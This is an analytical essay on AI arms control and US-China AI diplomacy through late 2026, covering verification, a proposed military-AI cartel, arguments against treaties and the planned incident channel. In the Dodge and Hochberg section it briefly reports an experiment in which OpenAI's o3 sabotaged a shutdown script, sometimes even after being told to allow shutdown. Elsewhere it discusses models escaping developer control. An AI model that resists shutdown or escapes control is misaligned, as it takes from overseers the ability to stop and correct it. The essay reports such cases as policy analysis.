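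Rival states could use shared evaluations, in which each state tests its models for agreed dangers, such as whether they help people make biological weapons. The tests could run on hardware that hides each side's model and questions from the other, and inspectors would confirm that the tested model was the one in use. Such tests are still immature, so a good result may be weak evidence of safety. States would do better to share only whether a model passed, because detailed scores could reveal a close race and tempt both sides to take fewer precautions.

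### A cartel to mark military AI

Vaynman and Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, propose an "AI cartel" that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might digitally watermark every military system, run these systems on special chips or isolated networks, and require them to produce understandable explanations of their decisions. The cartel would sell advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports.

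Vaynman and Volpe think the leading states would benefit from making their AI systems visible, because a military advantage deters rivals only if they can see it. Visible systems would also be easier to limit later if they became too dangerous or expensive. Companies might join in to charge governments higher prices, keep access to profitable markets and get help paying for compliance.

A watermark can identify a system as military, but its absence does not prove that a system is civilian, because a state that wanted to hide a weapon would leave the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe therefore add audits and monitoring, which bring back some of the intrusion they wanted to avoid. Separate hardware would be more useful than a watermark because it would be harder to conceal.

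The plan could also work for drones and missiles, where a state can choose to build military versions differently, but it does little about superintelligence, because the danger would come from a general model that its owner might never label as a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe assume that no major power will reach an important milestone long before the others, and that rivals will be able to see each other's breakthroughs. If both assumptions hold, a decisive military advantage is unlikely and the cartel addresses most of the remaining problem. But the companies already have unreleased models, which makes it doubtful that rivals will see each other's breakthroughs.

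### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). Dodge studies security policy at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies.

Critics of a treaty argue that it would bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They cite China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements. They also argue that China would gain from any rule that slowed the leader, since it is behind in both models and chips.

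They add that verification is impossible because a single model can draft a legal document, write fraudulent emails and help design proteins on the same day, with no change an inspector could see. They also worry because some of the nuclear technology knowledge shared for peaceful use ended up in weapons programmes. They want the United States to deny China advanced chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people, and to develop AI as fast as possible.

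A ban on military uses of AI would be hard to verify because inspectors can't tell what a model's owner will use it for. A limit on the size of training projects would be easier to verify because inspectors can count chips and estimate how much computing those chips have done. Verification would become somewhat harder if an agreement also had to control how people use existing models.

Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on tracking chips. They describe how smugglers allegedly misled suppliers about where servers were going, and how Chinese organisations sought restricted American chips through cloud services. They conclude that present controls leak badly but that proper enforcement could preserve the American advantage for up to ten years. If the United States can track chips well enough to enforce the controls, it could use the same records to verify a treaty. However, export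 controls can work reasonably well despite some leaks, whereas enough smuggled chips could defeat a treaty, and export records don't cover chips made in China. Still, it is hard to believe both that the controls can succeed and that verification is hopeless.

The historical examples support a narrower conclusion. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and chose not to act, so better inspection would not have helped. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. If a treaty would constrain the United States more than China, Washington has a reason to insist on inspections. If Chinese laboratories are also harder to infiltrate than American ones, as some analysts think, the United States would learn more from reciprocal inspections than China would.

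Dodge and Hochberg are more convincing when they argue that a treaty would disadvantage the leader. MIRI concedes that its treaty would give up the American lead in AI, and China would give up less for the same protection. Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the race is. Dodge and Hochberg report an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even after researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They call it "incredibly important" to control the spread of such systems, yet they also want America to build them as quickly as it can. Denying chips to China would not help Americans control their own systems, and it might strengthen China's fear of falling decisively behind, which could lead to a preventive attack.

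Governments that agree with Dodge and Hochberg would still have reasons to develop verification tools. Baker and colleagues note that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could replace some blanket export bans with narrower rules. In the 1970s, American and Soviet officials began working on equipment to measure nuclear explosions at close range, under a treaty neither country had ratified. Wade recalled spending "tons of money" on procedures that nobody used. When relations improved a decade later, scientists already had methods to try. Several of the AI tools need years of research, so governments that wait for a political agreement before starting could have no good way to check it.

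## Official talks between the United States and China, to December 2026

American and Chinese officials have not yet negotiated any limit on AI development that inspectors could verify. Since 2024 they have agreed that people should control certain military decisions and promised to set up a channel for warning each other about AI accidents. The published texts are only a few sentences long, and the two governments' versions do not always match.

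### From Geneva to Beijing

The two governments first held official talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to them the previous November. The White House said its delegation raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

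In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to both governments. The United States had adopted this policy in 2022, but China had not said so publicly before. The statement covers only the final decision, so it would still allow AI to run the early-warning system that gives a president a few minutes to judge whether missiles are on their way.

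The next formal step came when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) quotes him as saying such talks were possible because "we are in the lead". A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, then announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, though Trump and Bessent had informally confirmed it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

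The leaders also agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The phrase appears in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), and Chinese officials have often repeated it since. Xi has used it for the relationship as a whole, including trade and drug enforcement, so "strategic stability" seems to have a broader meaning here than nuclear strategists give it. This meaning is closest to the broadest sense that Acton reported, in which states live in harmony. The phrase does not commit either government to give up an ability to strike first.

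### Two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two countries' trade negotiators had discussed AI for the first time shortly before the visit, during their eighth round of consultations. The agreements that followed the summit therefore refer to the "next" exchange on AI.

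The American text, in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), establishes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" and a channel for "SI incidents". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes this passage. The Chinese list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), instead has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and a channel for "AI incidents". The State Council's wording is almost identical, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

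Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use his term, but it does not appear in the Chinese text. In the American text it means AI, so the name of the dialogue is not evidence that the governments have begun negotiating over systems far more capable than people.

Neither text defines an "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

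The Chinese side seems to have had a different test in mind. People close to the Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and that the governments would take up the details in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* describes the events that call for a warning as those in which a model escapes or its developers lose control of it. The two tests would cover different events. If an AI agent broke out of a company's test network and did no damage, its developers would have lost control of it, but national security might not be at risk. If terrorists used a model to attack hospitals, national security would be at risk even if the model's developers still had control of it.

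According to the same article, the November agenda would start with what counts as a major risk. Researchers at Brookings and at Tsinghua University in Beijing, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's international security centre, had already compared the two countries' AI vocabulary in an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019. The officials would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. The channel can hardly work until the two governments answer these questions.

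### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had talked about superintelligence and agreed that it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". They had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

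Bessent described a more specific agreement in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that the leaders agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first rule would require a person to take part each time a drone chose a target, while the second would allow a general to order an offensive and leave the rest to machines.

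The Chinese account of the meeting mentions neither rule. Xi's remark about human control concerns AI in general, and a government could accept it without changing anything in its armed forces. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military rule would work. It is therefore best to treat that rule as Bessent's account of a conversation until either government publishes a text. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is narrower, but it is firmer because both governments put it in writing.

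### Whether the dialogue met in November

It is still unclear whether the AI Dialogue held its November exchange. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as due that month.

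In a report published by The Korea Times, the South Korean news agency Yonhap said the "next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the exchange took place and produced the guardrails that Trump did not define. But the agenda described in October called for officials to settle definitions and reporting deadlines, and the two presidents could hardly have done that in an hour when they also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran.

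No announcement of a separate AI Dialogue meeting has come to light, which is mild evidence that none took place. China's Commerce Ministry announced the September talks on AI within days, and the first meeting of the two countries' new Board of Trade, held by video on 13 November, within a week. Officials could still have met quietly or postponed the meeting by a few weeks.

### What a rival can learn from each step

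| Step | What each side reveals | Whether the other can check | Misjudgement it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Which risks and restrictions worry it | No | Assuming that the rival does not care about AI safety |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Its stated policy on nuclear launches | No, because the proof lies inside secret command systems | Fearing that a computer could order a nuclear strike |
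| Agreement to hold a dialogue, May 2026 | That it is willing to talk | Yes, by whether officials turn up | Assuming that the rival will never discuss restraint |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Its accidents, once the rules exist | Partly, since the victim may discover an accident nobody reported | Taking an accident for an attack |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | An intention that only one side has described | No | Fearing that a rival's machines could start a war without orders |

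None of these steps reveals how large a rival's programme is or how far it has got. They may help prevent an accidental war, which is a real danger, but they would not correct a false belief about who is ahead, like the American belief in the missile gap. They also would not reassure a government considering a preventive attack because it expects to lose the race.

The statements about human control are useful even though nobody can verify them. A government that has made one publicly may find it harder to approve an automated system later, and its own officers can cite the promise to argue against such a system. But a commander under attack has little reason to rely on a rival's unverifiable promise.

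### The incident channel and the nuclear hotline

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was in fact a teleprinter line. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Khrushchev's messages took hours to reach Washington. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments signed a memorandum that set the cable's route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, specified the machines at each end, and made each government responsible for getting messages to its leader promptly.

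The line proved useful in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* during the Six-Day War. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying towards the area to help the ship. Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to nuclear war. This agreement is a closer precedent for the AI channel than their earlier hotline, because it set out what each side had to report, while the hotline did not oblige them to report anything. Washington and Beijing have promised the channel but have not yet published any obligation to use it. Bessent said in November that the two countries were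 still setting it up, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

AI accidents may be harder to report than nuclear ones. Armed forces guard their own nuclear weapons and are likely to detect an accidental explosion. The first people to notice that an AI system had escaped would probably work for a private company, which might keep quiet because it feared publicity or hoped to fix the problem first. For governments to warn each other, each country would also need rules requiring its own companies to report accidents to the government quickly.

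An unreliable channel could even make some accidents more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems in one country carry out 100 cyberattacks on the other, 50 by accident and 50 on their government's orders. The government reports 40 of the accidents, but also falsely reports 10 of the deliberate attacks as accidents. Four in five warnings are then true, so they are useful. But when no warning comes, the chance that an attack was deliberate is also four in five, whereas without the channel it would have been one in two. The victim is therefore more likely to retaliate for the 10 unreported accidents. A warning is most convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed the attack, because a government that has been caught has an obvious reason to claim it was an accident.

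### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have direct lines of communication, but their record is poor. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador tried for hours to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. In August 2022 China cancelled several military dialogues in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The following February an American pilot shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries' leaders agreed to restore military contacts in November 2023, but in July 2024 Beijing suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons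 sales to Taiwan.

The equipment worked in these cases, so better technology would not have helped. Chinese officers may need approval from political leaders before they can say anything, and Beijing uses silence as a protest. Chinese officials have also argued that safety arrangements encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

That last argument has less force for AI, since a warning about an escaped model does not make it easier for American ships to approach China. Silence as a protest is a more serious problem, because an unexplained cyberattack would be most dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan, when Beijing would be most likely to stop taking calls. A warning can help even without a reply, as long as somebody reads it, so the channel would be safer if technical staff ran it and used it for routine messages every day, as the operators of the Moscow line did with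 their regular tests.

In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees such arrangements as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). That would be an improvement, because the present arrangement depends heavily on that relationship. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

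### A bilateral deal or a step towards global rules

The two governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. After the September summit, Guo said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that the dialogue with the United States should run alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Yuyuan Tantian's third topic for November was letting more countries take part. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

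This dispute need not delay the incident channel, because two governments can warn each other without asking anyone else. It would matter more for common safety rules. In a Caixin opinion article, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. Such rules could prevent accidents, whereas the channel would only let governments report them. Trump might refuse this kind of regulation, but the two governments could begin by comparing the tests their companies already run.

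Several analysts see slow progress as normal. A Fudan University commentary (2026) credits the May summit with making strategic dialogue on AI more pragmatic and calls the long-term prospects promising. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, an expert forum at Stanford, includes the view that starting to build institutions was a profound but less noticed achievement of the summit. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that the governments might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington might move slowly and that California could try cooperation first. A state could help develop reporting rules, but it cannot make commitments on behalf of the American armed forces.

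Arms control has often begun with modest contacts, as the optimists say. But the United States and the Soviet Union took eight years to get from the Moscow hotline to a duty to report nuclear accidents, and AI is changing much faster than nuclear weapons did in the 1960s.

### Chips and the wish to stay ahead

American export controls have caused friction since Geneva. In the months before the May 2026 summit, Washington relaxed some of them, including those on Nvidia's H200 chip, but kept strict limits on the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, as DigiChina describes. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power.

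The United States had also signed an agreement with nine countries on the supply chain for AI. Asked about it the same day, Mao said that nobody should divide the field by ideology or form closed and exclusive groups (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The summit still went ahead, even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Bessent said the leaders did not discuss the matter. The talks have so far proved more durable than the nuclear laboratory exchanges, which a spying accusation ended in 1999.

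Bessent argues that the rule on military decisions has nothing to do with competition. He is largely right, because each side can keep a person in charge of its weapons and still race to build better models. An agreement to share information about the race would affect competition. If Chinese officials declared how much compute they had, American officials would learn which restricted chips had got through and could use that information to close gaps in the restrictions. American companies have a similar reason to stay silent, since Beijing would learn that an unreleased model existed if they reported its escape.

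The controls also make China's progress harder to judge. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind. He may be right, but the low number of orders could also mean that Chinese chips are better than he thinks. In the 1940s American analysts expected a uranium shortage to delay the Soviet bomb, and their estimates of when it would be ready were several years too late.

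In May Bessent said that Washington could hold talks because the United States was ahead, and in November he called keeping that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. A government that feels secure may well negotiate more calmly, but if talks depend on a comfortable lead, they are most likely to fail when China catches up. That is also when the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts that both sides will take the fewest precautions. Beijing, meanwhile, has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

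The AI talks are likely to be tested soon, as Trump and Xi plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The AI talks began within the trade negotiations, and Bessent has led both for the American side, so a new dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks before the incident channel is ready. The two governments could reduce that risk by giving the channel its own staff and a rule that it stays open when other talks stop.
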